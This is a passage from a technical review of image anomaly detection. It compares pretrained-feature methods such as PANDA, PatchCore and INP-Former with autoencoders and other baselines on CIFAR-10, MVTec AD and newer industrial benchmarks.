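*PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) begins with a detector that needs no training of its own. It stores the features that a large ResNet trained on ImageNet computes for the normal images, and scores a test image by the distance from its features to the *k* nearest stored ones. This baseline averaged 92.5% on CIFAR-10. Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis (2020), in *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder*, had applied almost the same rule, the distance to the single nearest normal image, to raw pixels and to autoencoder codes. *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022) lists results for two other competing methods: LSA, an autoencoder that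 also estimates the density of its codes, and OCGAN, which uses a generative adversarial network.

| Representation and score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, reconstruction error | 56.7% | 82.3% |
| Improved autoencoder, reconstruction error | 55.3% | 88.1% |
| Raw pixels, nearest neighbour | 59.6% | 91.4% |
| Plain autoencoder's codes, nearest neighbour | 60.6% | 91.6% |
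| Improved autoencoder's codes, nearest neighbour | 69.6% | 93.9% |
| LSA | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| OCGAN | 65.7% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet features, nearest neighbours | 92.5% | 94.5% |

The four nearest-neighbour rows differ mainly in the representation. On CIFAR-10, a plain autoencoder's codes were only one point better than raw pixels. The improved autoencoder, which combines filters of several sizes and averages its codes over the image, added nine points, and ImageNet features added another 23. Scoring by reconstruction error stayed barely above guessing even with the improved design, so an autoencoder's codes can evidently become more useful without its residuals doing so.

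On Fashion-MNIST, the same change from pixels to ImageNet features raised the score by only three points. Its pictures show single items of clothing against a black background, so two pairs of trousers match well even when compared pixel by pixel. Someone who tested only on Fashion-MNIST might conclude that the choice of representation hardly matters.

### Predicting rotations

The strongest competitor in the comparison by Reiss and colleagues was MHRot, which averaged 90.1% on CIFAR-10 without outside data. It is self-supervised, meaning that its training labels come from the images themselves. MHRot rotates and shifts normal images and trains a network to identify the change. A network trained on horses should predict a frog's rotation less accurately, so poor predictions suggest an anomaly.

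Starting the rotation-prediction network from ImageNet weights, rather than training it from scratch, lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 86.6%. The network trained from scratch identified the rotation of 94.0% of normal images but only 51.6% of anomalous ones. With pretrained weights, the figures were 92.3% and 61.3%. The method detects anomalies by the network's errors on them, and pretraining reduced those errors. Autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies too well have much the same problem. Pretrained features are valuable when the score measures where an image lies among normal images, but they can harm a detector that relies on the network failing on anomalies.

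### Images unlike those in ImageNet

Reiss and colleagues included aerial images, microscope images of white blood cells, and fine distinctions between species, because a common argument against pretrained features was that they would be of little use on images unlike everyday photographs. The table gives the number of normal training images per category, followed by the AUROCs. DeepSVDD trains an autoencoder, keeps its encoder, and adjusts it to pull the features of normal images together.

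| Dataset | Normal images | One-class support vector machine | DeepSVDD | MHRot | ImageNet features with kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 64.7% | 64.8% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 groups | 2,500 | 62.6% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| Cats and dogs | 10,000 | 51.7% | 50.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Aerial images | 649 | 70.7% | 70.0% | 73.3% | 93.0% |
| White blood cells | 59 | 75.4% | 71.2% | 57.7% | 87.4% |
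| Bird species | 30 | 62.0% | 60.8% | 64.4% | 95.3% |
| Flower species | 10 | 74.5% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 94.1% |

The pretrained features scored highest on every dataset, including one of defective factory parts. They beat MHRot by only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark, but by about 30 points on the blood cells, birds and flowers, which are also the smallest datasets. The nearest-neighbour baseline uses the training images only as reference points, so it can work with ten photographs of a flower, which are far too few to train a network from scratch.

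The blood-cell result is the least precise because the test set had only 62 images. If the four cell types were equally common, the AUROC for a single type would have a standard error of about four points. The 12-point lead over the next best method is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

*Transformaly* (2021) likewise calls it surprising that pretrained features work well on data very different from the pretraining set. Only a year earlier, *Uninformed Students* (2020) had noted that researchers routinely used such features for other tasks but had not yet explored them thoroughly for anomaly detection.

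### How fine-tuning can destroy the features

ImageNet features record many differences that are irrelevant to a given task. A detector for which cats are normal has no use for the difference between a tabby and a Siamese, and that difference makes the cats spread out. Fine-tuning, which continues the network's training on the normal images, could pack them more tightly. Reiss and colleagues use the compactness loss, the same loss as DeepSVDD,

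$$L_{\text{compact}} = \sum_{x} \lVert \psi(x) - c \rVert^2,$$

where $\psi(x)$ is the feature vector of a normal image $x$ and $c$ is the average normal vector before fine-tuning.

The loss reaches zero if the network outputs $c$ for every normal image. The easiest way to do that is to output $c$ for every input, which makes anomalies impossible to detect. This failure is called collapse. As with autoencoders, the training loss doesn't measure how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. The features also start to deteriorate long before they reach a single point, because the network loses distinctions that are unnecessary for normal images but would be needed to detect anomalies.

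DeepSVDD removes the bias terms to prevent collapse. These are the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. With a bias, training can set all of a layer's weights to zero, so that it outputs the same constant for every input. Reiss and colleagues found that removing the biases made no difference to the results and that DeepSVDD's fine-tuning achieved little. When they replaced the fine-tuning with whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the features equal variance and removes their correlations, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 64.8% to 64.6%. Distance from the mean after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance.

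PANDA keeps the usual architecture and comes in three versions. The simplest stops training after a fixed number of small batches of images, about 2,300. Early in training, anomalies move towards the centre more slowly than normal images do, so they become easier to detect. Later, the anomalies collapse to the centre too. The best time to stop differs between datasets, and finding it would require labelled anomalies.

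Another version avoids choosing a single moment. It saves a copy of the network every five passes through the data and scores a test image with all of them:

$$s(x) = \max_t \frac{\lVert \psi_t(x) - c \rVert^2}{\bar{s}_t},$$

where $\psi_t$ is the $t$-th copy and $\bar{s}_t$ is the average squared distance of the normal training images under that copy. Suppose the normal average falls from 10 to 4 and then to 1, while the squared distance of a particular anomaly falls from 15 to 8 and then to 1.1. The ratios are 1.5, 2 and 1.1, and the image gets a score of 2. The final collapse does no harm because the earlier copy still counts.

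The third version borrows elastic weight consolidation from research on teaching networks new tasks without erasing old ones. It adds a penalty for changing the weights:

$$L = L_{\text{compact}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a pretrained weight, $\theta_i^*$ its new value, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ measures how sensitive ImageNet classification is to that weight, so changes to the weights that matter most for classification are penalized most. $F_i$ is computed only once, from 100 batches of ImageNet images. With this penalty, the network could train on more than 7,800 batches of CIFAR-10 without collapsing.

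The table compares these versions with the unchanged features and with joint training, an older method that continues ImageNet classification training during fine-tuning, using about 50,000 labelled images.

| Dataset | Unchanged features | Joint training | Fixed stopping | Best copy per image | Elastic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.1% | 91.1% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
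| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0% | 96.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Aerial images | 93.0% | 93.1% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Collapse is visible in the figures for cats and dogs, where fine-tuning with fixed stopping made the features four points worse than no fine-tuning. The elastic penalty never did worse than the unchanged features, though it gained nothing on CIFAR-100. Someone with only normal images cannot tell which method will be best for a new dataset, so the elastic penalty looks like the most cautious choice. Its largest gain, 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, is small compared with the 23-point gap between ImageNet features and the best autoencoder codes.

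The scoring rule mattered even less. With the fine-tuned features, kNN distance scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and plain distance from the centre scored 94.2%. These results fit the view in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* much better than the eyeglasses results did, probably because a new object changes many features at once.

*Transformaly* avoids collapse by keeping the pretrained network frozen. It trains a second network to imitate the first on normal images and uses the differences between their outputs as additional features. The second network tends to imitate the first poorly on unfamiliar images. The method fits one Gaussian to the original features and another to the differences, then multiplies the two likelihoods. The original features stay the same even if the second network deteriorates.

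### Training against stand-in anomalies

Collapse no longer solves the training task when the training set also includes images that aren't normal. In outlier exposure, researchers add a large collection of miscellaneous pictures as stand-ins for anomalies and train the network to separate them from the normal images, which it could not do if it gave every input the same output.

Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Anomaly Detection by Residual Adaptation*, combined outlier exposure with ImageNet pretraining and raised the best average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 99.0%. The previous record also used stand-ins, but its network started from random weights. Their method freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. In its simplest form, a layer computes

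$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l) + V_l x_l,$$

where $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $f_l$ is the frozen pretrained part, and only the matrix $V_l$ changes. The full method mixes several corrections, in proportions that depend on the image. With one correction per layer the average was 98.3%, and with four it was 99.0%. The frozen part can serve many detectors at once. Ten detectors with two corrections per layer needed 20.2 million weights in total, compared with 62.1 million for ten separate networks.

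In a later version, *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021) also tried training all the weights, with a penalty proportional to their squared distance from the pretrained values. This reached 99.1%. The categories hardest for the nearest-neighbour baseline improved most, with birds rising from 85.5% to 98.6% and cats from 85.5% to 97.0%.

These results are not directly comparable with PANDA's 96.2%, because PANDA was trained only on normal images. When Reiss and colleagues added stand-ins, their average rose to 98.9%. But on Fashion-MNIST, stand-ins lowered it from 95.6% to 91.8%. The normal and anomalous clothes are all in greyscale, while the stand-ins were colour photographs, so the network could separate the normal clothes from the stand-ins by colour without learning anything about clothes.

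The choice of stand-ins matters even more in an experiment by Deecke and colleagues. Their method scored 99.1% with stand-ins from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look just like those of CIFAR-10 but show other categories, and only 79.8% with house numbers from SVHN. Nearest neighbours in fixed ImageNet features, which use no stand-ins, scored almost 13 points higher than the 79.8%.

Li and colleagues found that a density of normal data lacks information about what anomalies are likely to look like, and stand-ins supply some of it. In an example from Deecke and colleagues, a pretrained network fine-tuned only on photographs of a robot arm holding a red cone scored a blue cone as more normal than the red one, with an AUROC of 11.7%. Stand-ins in other colours, but not blue, raised the AUROC to 100%.

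### More than one normal category

An average near 99% leaves little room for improvement, but the task is easy. When only cats are normal, the detector can flag anything that doesn't look broadly like a cat. Deecke and colleagues also report the reverse task, with nine CIFAR-10 categories as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. Nearest neighbours in fixed pretrained features scored 71.7% on this task, compared with 92.5% when a single category was normal. A held-out dog now has cats, deer and horses among its possible neighbours. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found house numbers harder to separate from CIFAR-10 than from faces.

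Their own method scored 95.1% with CIFAR-100 as stand-ins. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only one test image in ten is an anomaly. Average precision accounts for this. It is the share of flagged images that are anomalies, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient, and random guessing would score about 10%. The method's average precision was 74.6% on CIFAR-10 and 49.5% on STL-10, a similar collection with larger images. On STL-10, it fell to 32.2% when dogs were the anomaly.

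Deecke and colleagues used this harder task to test what their penalty contributes. Average precision on CIFAR-10 was 60.3% from random starting weights and 64.9% from pretrained weights without a penalty, so most of the benefit of pretraining appeared only when something limited how far the weights could move. The elastic penalty that PANDA relies on did little better, at 66.4%. They argue that it preserves what the network needs to classify ImageNet, a task it no longer has to perform. PANDA's results need not conflict with this. A stiff penalty is useful when training without stand-ins because it has to prevent collapse. Stand-ins remove that danger, and the same stiffness then hinders learning.

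Averages over categories can also hide failures within the easier task. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) reports an average AUROC of 93.8% on CIFAR-10, but marks some pairs of categories that scored below 80%. The result for one normal category is also an average, taken over nine kinds of anomaly. If cats were normal and a detector scored 88% against each of eight other categories and 65.5% against dogs, its average would be 85.5%, the same as the baseline's actual result for cats. Someone who wants to keep dogs out of a cat shelter's photo archive should look at the result for cats against dogs.

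Newer work mostly uses tests with many normal categories, which are far from solved for networks trained only on the normal data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* lists an AUROC of about 78% for kNN distance when the classifiers are trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-10. Some researchers still apply classical rules to fixed features. Mahjabin (2026), in *Anomaly Detection with Pre-trained CNN Features*, studies several such rules because they take little compute and are easy to interpret.

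### Had the network already seen the anomalies?

ImageNet's thousand labels include more than a hundred breeds of dog, as well as cats, frogs, trucks and ships. When dogs serve as the anomaly in CIFAR-10, the pretrained network has already been trained on labelled images to tell them from cats. Deecke and colleagues call the nine anomalous categories "true outliers" because CIFAR-100 contains none of them. That is correct for the CIFAR-100 stand-ins, but the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains several of these categories.

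Reiss and colleagues write that the extra supervision from ImageNet comes at "virtually no cost", which is true in practice because anyone can download the weights, but this supervision affects what the benchmark measures. An autoencoder trained only on cats has to detect dogs without having seen any, whereas the pretrained network has already learned to distinguish cats from dogs. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to which detector to use on everyday photographs, but a less fair test of how well each handles unfamiliar objects. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (Perera and Patel, 2019) more explicitly presents the external dataset as a source of knowledge for the detector.

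Prior exposure cannot be the whole explanation. The baseline scored 87.4% on types of white blood cell, for which ImageNet has no labels, and 94.1% on flowers, for which it has hardly any. Flowers do appear in ImageNet, for instance in pictures of bees, but the network was not trained with labels that separate one species from another.

A small experiment by Deecke and colleagues removed the overlap of categories. They trained a LeNet, a very small network, to classify CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it with stand-ins. A one-class support vector machine on its features improved on guessing by 6.7% when single CIFAR-10 categories were normal. The improvement was 5.1% without the classification stage and 4.6% with self-supervision. Learning to classify other categories therefore helped by more than the variation between training runs, but all three detectors were poor. The experiment can't show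 how much of the baseline's 92.5% depends on overlap, because a LeNet trained on 50,000 small images is too weak a substitute for a large ResNet.

A direct test would be to train the large network on ImageNet without any dog images, then check whether its features still distinguish dogs from cats when cats are the normal class. A modest drop in detection accuracy would mean that the features capture animal shapes in general, while a large drop would mean that the benchmark scores depended mostly on the network having seen the anomalous classes in training. Until this is tested, results on blood cells and flowers are a better guide than CIFAR-10 for anyone whose anomalies don't belong to an ImageNet class.

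## Defects in manufactured parts: patch features against reconstruction

Factory inspection tests pretrained features on defects such as scratches, dents and cracks, for which ImageNet has no labels. These defects are also much smaller than an object from a new class.

### MVTec AD

The usual benchmark is MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec released in 2019. It has 5,354 images in 15 categories. Five are textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and ten are objects (bottle, cable, capsule, hazelnut, metal nut, pill, screw, toothbrush, transistor and zipper). *Multi-AD* (2026) counts 73 types of defect, including scratches, stains, cracks, deformations and missing parts. The 3,629 training images show only flawless items. The 1,725 test images include flawless and defective items, with every defect outlined pixel by pixel.

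A detector can flag a whole image, which is enough to take a part off the line, or mark where the defect is, which helps someone find the cause. Image-level AUROC measures how well it flags images. Researchers can measure how well it locates defects with an AUROC over pixels, but large defects dominate the result. If an image has one defect of 9,900 pixels and another of 100, a detector that marks all of the large one and none of the small one finds 99% of the defective pixels. Its per-region overlap, or PRO, is only 50%, because PRO averages the share of each defect that the detector covers. Researchers usually average PRO over all thresholds that wrongly flag at most 30% of normal pixels, then rescale the result so that a perfect detector gets 100%.

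### One Gaussian for the whole image

Rippel and colleagues pass the flawless images of a category through an EfficientNet classifier trained on ImageNet. They average the features over the image at each of the network's nine levels and fit one Gaussian per level. A test image's score is the sum of its Mahalanobis distances from the nine Gaussians. This detector had an average AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 78.8% for a pixel autoencoder they trained on the same categories. The autoencoder improved to 81.8% when they ignored specks of reconstruction error below a minimum size, but they set that size using the defects in the test set, which a real user would not have.

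They also tested each level separately, with three distances from the mean:

| Level | Euclidean | Each feature divided by its standard deviation | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 51.6% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 62.6% | 66.1% | 82.1% |
| 7 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| 9 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 93.1% |

Level 7 alone did better than the sum of all nine levels, but finding the best level requires labelled defects. The choice of distance mattered almost as much as the choice of level. Nearest-neighbour distance on averaged features, which did very well on CIFAR-10, had earlier reached only 85.5% on MVTec AD with another network. A small defect, unlike a new object, changes the averaged features only slightly, but the Mahalanobis distance can magnify that change.

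### Directions in which normal parts hardly vary

To find out which changes the distance was picking up, Rippel and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the features and discarded some of the directions before fitting the Gaussian. The level-7 results were:

| Directions kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7% |
| Those with the most variance, 99% of the total | 93.4% |
| Those with the most variance, 95% of the total | 87.1% |
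| Those with the least variance, 1% of the total | 96.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 0.01% of the total | 89.6% |

Discarding 99% of the variance reduced detection performance by 0.6 points, while discarding the other 1% reduced it by 3.3 points. In the last row, an average of about 16 directions remained, and these were still enough to detect most defects.

This helps to explain why a network trained only on normal parts does badly. Flawless bottles have no cracks, so a feature that responds to cracks is nearly constant in the training data, and learning it does little to help the network summarise those data. A network trained on ImageNet already has such features because they were useful for classifying ImageNet images.

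Li and colleagues found the opposite when the normal data were ImageNet categories. Giving less weight to the directions with little variance helped to detect new categories. The results probably differ because the normal data vary in different ways. A new animal differs from familiar ones in much the same ways as they differ from each other, such as shape and colouring, whereas a cracked bottle differs from flawless ones in a way that they never differ from each other.

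The fitted Gaussian was much better at ranking images than at setting a threshold. Rippel and colleagues chose a cut-off that should have flagged 4.6% of flawless items. It flagged 19.3% at level 7 of the smallest EfficientNet and 56.0% with the larger network from the tables above, even though that network's AUROC was 97.1%. Most categories have only a few hundred training images, too few for a reliable covariance matrix, and the flag rates were this high even with artificially altered copies of the images added. A factory would do better to set the threshold on flawless items kept out of the fitting.

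### A memory of normal patches

A detector can score each vector in a layer's grid separately, as the description of one patch of the image, instead of averaging them. Suppose a scratch crosses 4 of 784 patches and makes them five times as far from normal as the rest. The average distance rises by only 2%, but the largest distance is five times as big.

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, build a detector called PatchCore on this idea:

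1. Pass the flawless images through a Wide ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and take the feature grids from the second and third of its four blocks.
2. Average each vector with those of the eight surrounding positions, so that it also reflects its neighbourhood.
3. Enlarge the coarser grid to match the finer one and combine the two vectors at each position.
4. Store the resulting vectors in a memory $\mathcal{M}$.
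5. Thin out the memory by repeatedly keeping the vector that is farthest from all those already kept.

The basic score of a test image $x$, with patch vectors $P(x)$, is

$$s(x) = \max_{p \in P(x)}\ \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert p - m \rVert.$$

The inner minimum is the distance from a patch to the most similar normal patch, and the outer maximum is the largest of these distances in the image. PatchCore then raises the score if the normal patch matched at that largest distance is itself rare. Plotting every patch's distance at its position in the image gives a map of the defect.

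*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that an image yields 784 patches, so a category with 200 to 300 training images yields about 200,000 vectors. A random sample of these would consist mostly of common patches, such as plain background, and might miss a rare but normal one, such as part of a printed logo, which would then cause false alarms. With the method in step 5, Roth and colleagues discarded 99% of the vectors. This reduced the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds, while the AUROC fell only from 99.1% to 99.0%.

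With a quarter of the vectors, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, at a threshold chosen using the test labels. An ensemble of three networks using larger images raised the AUROC to 99.6%. Even the single network beat the 96.3% that Rippel and colleagues had reached with a classifier trained on labelled defects. They had regarded that figure as an upper limit, but a classifier trained on so few defects evidently does not provide one.

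An earlier detector, PaDiM, also works on patches but fits a separate Gaussian at each position of the grid. It reached 95.3%, or 97.9% with a network chosen for the task. Its Gaussians are only meaningful if the parts always lie in the same place. PatchCore can compare a patch with normal patches from any position, but it may therefore miss a normal-looking component in the wrong place. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) combines the two approaches by rescaling the patch vectors with their covariance before storing them.

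### Why photographs of animals help, and which layers work best

A classifier that tells dog breeds apart needs features that respond to fine differences in texture and outline. The same features can respond when a thin line crosses smooth leather or a stain interrupts the grain of wood. They can help detect a scratch without representing scratches as such, as long as the scratched patch gets a vector unlike those of normal patches.

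The earliest layers describe very small areas, and in tests by Rippel and colleagues they did little better than guessing. According to Roth and colleagues, the last layers lose the location of details and are biased towards ImageNet's categories. Their detector, PatchCore, matched the best earlier detectors using features from the second block alone, and adding the third block improved it further. For videos of pedestrians, which look more like ImageNet photographs, they used the third and fourth blocks instead.

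Rippel and colleagues got their best results from level 7 of 9, which is deeper than the layers PatchCore uses. Their method averages over the whole image, so it loses the location of details at every level and benefits less from a fine grid. The best layer therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the defect.

### Students that imitate a teacher

In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann and colleagues use pretrained features without storing them. A small teacher network learns from ImageNet images to reproduce the features of a larger classifier, describing the patch around each pixel with 128 numbers. Three student networks with the same design start from random weights and learn to predict the teacher's output using only flawless images of one category. On a defect, the students should make larger errors and disagree more with one another.

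For $M$ students with outputs $S_i$, mean output $\bar{S}$, and the teacher's standardised output $T$ at a pixel, the error and the disagreement are

$$e = \lVert \bar{S} - T \rVert^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert S_i \rVert^2 - \lVert \bar{S} \rVert^2.$$

If the teacher's output were the single number 4 and the students predicted 1, 2 and 3, the error would be 4 and the disagreement 0.67. The method standardises both values using held-out flawless images, then adds them.

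Like an autoencoder, this detector relies on a network failing on anomalies. The failure is more likely here because the students cannot succeed by copying the input. They have to compute the teacher's features, and they were trained only on normal patches. Failure is still not guaranteed, since a student with the teacher's architecture could in principle learn to reproduce its features on every input.

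The results depend heavily on patch size. With patches 17 pixels wide, the PRO was 94.3% on wood and 54.0% on transistors. With patches 65 pixels wide, it was 72.5% on wood and 70.1% on transistors. A small scratch takes up little of a large patch, so the students can still predict the teacher's output well. A small patch may show too little of a large defect, such as a missing imprint on a capsule. Averaging the scores from three patch sizes gave a PRO of 91.4% over all categories, compared with 85.7% for the largest size alone.

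Bergmann and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbour distance on the teacher's features, but it reached a PRO of only 64.0% with 5,000 stored vectors. PatchCore later reached 93.1% with 1% of its vectors, or roughly 2,000, so the number of stored vectors cannot explain the lower score. Bergmann and colleagues had first reduced the features to the directions holding 95% of the variance. According to Rippel and colleagues' results, this discards much of the information about defects, which may explain the gap, though the two detectors also used different features and chose their stored vectors differently.

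### Pixel autoencoders on the same parts

In the MVTec AD results, the second autoencoder compares images by structural similarity, which depends on local brightness, contrast and pattern instead of single pixels.

| Detector | AUROC, whole images | PRO, location |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel autoencoder, squared error | 78.8–81.8% | – |
| Pixel autoencoder, structural similarity | – | 69.4% |
| Students, largest patches | – | 85.7% |
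| Students, three patch sizes | – | 91.4% |
| Gaussian on averaged features | 95.2% | – |
| PatchCore, a quarter of the vectors | 99.1% | 93.4% |

Saeedi and Giusti, in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Inspection using Convolutional Autoencoder* (2022), found an exception. They photographed six types of zipper cursor, the sliding part of a zipper, with only 28 to 60 flawless training images per type. Their pixel autoencoder had an average AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 82.1% for kNN distance on pretrained features. On eight MVTec categories with rigid shapes, the pretrained features were ahead, with 84.6% against 76.9%. (These two averages are recalculated from the results for each category; the paper prints 83.3% and 75.3%.)

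Saeedi and Giusti attribute the autoencoder's success to the simpler appearance of the cursors. Simply comparing each cursor's pixels with those of the most similar flawless cursor scored 87.8%, slightly better than the autoencoder, and this supports their explanation. When parts look alike and are carefully aligned, most pixel differences come from defects, so better features can add little. Their pretrained features were also at a disadvantage because the method kept only each feature's largest value over the whole image and then used Euclidean distance.

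Their own detector combines reconstruction with pretrained features. An autoencoder reconstructs the image of the part, a pretrained network extracts features from the map of reconstruction errors, and kNN distance scores those features. The combination reached 94.4% on the cursors and 91.1% on the eight MVTec categories. The autoencoder removes most of what is normal, and the pretrained network can respond to the shape of the remaining error, such as a thin line, whereas a sum of squares measures only its size.

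### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Another kind of hybrid extracts the pretrained features first and then reconstructs them. Bergmann and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder that compressed each of the teacher's 128-number vectors to 10 numbers. Its PRO was 79.0%, ten points higher than the pixel autoencoder's.

This may work because the reconstruction error from principal component analysis lies in the directions where normal data vary least, and in pretrained features those directions were found to reveal defects. A pixel autoencoder's error also includes details that are hard to reproduce exactly, such as sharp edges and wood grain, even on a flawless part.

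Luo and colleagues introduced INP-Former, a detector of this type, in 2025. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) describes how it works. A frozen network called DINOv2, trained on unlabelled pictures, computes the patch features. INP-Former summarises the test image's features in six vectors, called prototypes, that represent its main normal patterns. A decoder then tries to rebuild all the patch features using these prototypes, and the score at each position depends on the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors. A small defect should have no prototype of its own, so the decoder should rebuild it badly.

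In the reproduction, a single model for all 15 categories reached an AUROC of 99.7% and a PRO of 95.0%. Removing the prototypes from a simplified version lowered its score from 99.6% to 98.2%. This is still far better than any pixel autoencoder in the table, so most of the advantage seems to come from the features. *SwinAD* (2026) also reconstructs pretrained features, taken from several stages of a network.

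### Pretraining on defects

Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ADPretrain*, argue that ImageNet is the wrong dataset for pretraining features to detect defects, because its pictures look different from factory images and nothing in the training distinguishes normal from abnormal. They use Real-IAD instead, which *MambaADv2* (2026) calls the largest industrial benchmark to date. It has 151,050 images of 30 kinds of product, and 51,329 of the images show defects.

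The method keeps a pretrained network frozen. It subtracts from each patch vector the most similar vector found in eight normal reference images, so the result describes how the patch differs from normal rather than what the product looks like. A small additional network, trained on Real-IAD, then makes these difference vectors short for normal patches and long for defects, and increases the angle between the two groups. Detectors such as PatchCore can use the output in place of their usual features.

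With one version of DINOv2, this training raised PatchCore's AUROC from 95.5% to 99.0% on MVTec AD, and from 82.8% to 92.9% on VisA, which covers 12 kinds of object. But the original PatchCore had already reached 99.1% on MVTec AD with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so on that dataset the training only made up for a less suitable network. On a set of metal parts, with a larger DINOv2, the training lowered PatchCore's AUROC from 93.6% to 90.7%.

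A further test on VisA, with a different network, measured the effects of the difference vectors and the training separately. PatchCore scored 91.6% with the usual features, 92.9% with the difference vectors alone, and 94.6% after the training on Real-IAD, so over a third of the improvement needed no training on defects. When the researchers trained the whole network instead of keeping it frozen, the score dropped to 78.4%, which they attributed to damage to its general visual abilities.

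Special pretraining is promising, but the case for it is not yet as strong as the paper suggests. The labelled defects in Real-IAD play much the same role as the stand-in anomalies of Deecke and colleagues, so detectors that use them have an advantage over those that have seen only normal parts. A company with a large archive of defects from other products could well gain the same advantage.

### The harder benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

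*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading methods on MVTec AD and VisA often differ by less than one percentage point, so MVTec AD no longer distinguishes good detectors from better ones. The new dataset has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent vials, overlapping walnuts and shiny sheet metal. Some defects are extremely small, and some test images have lighting that the training images lack. MVTec keeps part of the annotations secret and scores submissions on its own server.

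INP-Former's image-level AUROC fell from 99.7% on MVTec AD to 63.4% on MVTec AD 2 when Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained it with its default settings. Its per-region overlap (PRO), which measures how well it locates defects, was 54.9% when up to 30% of normal pixels could be flagged, but 26.7% when the limit was 5%, which is closer to what a factory could tolerate. A single prototype worked better than six, the reverse of the result on the older benchmarks, and the researchers could not explain why.

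Specialised entries do better. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports results in F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged pixels that are defective and recall $R$ is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. Its detector extends *SuperAD* (2025), a descendant of PatchCore. ISVL, the best entry in the 2025 competition, was largely based on INP-Former.

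| Detector | Average, familiar lighting | Average, mixed lighting | Vials | Sheet metal | Cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 42.8% | 59.5% | 17.3% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% | 44.0% | 69.7% | 17.0% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 11.6% |

The last three columns are for familiar lighting. SuperADD still compares patches with a memory of normal ones and trains no weights. It takes its features from DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, and processes large images window by window. It also randomly brightens and darkens the normal images so the memory covers some changes in lighting. Its lead over ISVL is more impressive because the 2026 rules required the same settings for every product, whereas successful entries in 2025 had often been tuned to each one. Reconstruction is still clearly better on sheet metal.

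PatchCore's F1 of 3.7% makes its features look worse than they are. F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold, and a poor threshold can produce a very low F1 even when the scores rank reasonably well. SuperADD sets its threshold at 1.3 to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal images.

SuperADD's remaining failures include barely visible flaws on cans, thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly. It also has trouble when something is missing, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents of a vial. A separate MVTec dataset, MVTec LOCO AD, includes logical defects such as missing or misplaced parts.

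## One odd attribute among many: information that distance scores miss

An unusual expression on a face is harder to detect than a crack in a bottle, because normal faces also vary in age, hairstyle and pose. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue that a detector becomes less sensitive to one odd attribute as its features record more attributes unrelated to the anomaly. They call such features over-expressive. Adding attributes can also help, because features that leave out the relevant attribute are insufficient.

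Their simplest example uses medical records instead of images. The Pima dataset contains eight attributes for each patient, such as glucose level and age, and records who has diabetes. The team stored the records of healthy patients and scored new patients by kNN distance, adding attributes one at a time from most to least relevant. Detection improved up to four attributes and got worse with each one after that.

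### The same features with and without labels

For images, the researchers used three collections in which each picture is labeled for several attributes. Cars3D has 17,568 pictures of cars seen from different heights (elevation) and sides (azimuth). The Radboud Faces Database, or RaFD, has 8,040 photographs of people showing various emotions, with their heads at different angles. The third collection consists of 39,829 CelebA portraits.

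In each experiment, a single attribute defines the anomaly. For example, if happy faces are normal, every other expression is anomalous, regardless of who the person is. The team treated three values of each attribute as normal, one at a time, and averaged the AUROCs. They scored the features by kNN distance with $k = 10$ and with a linear probe trained on labelled anomalies.

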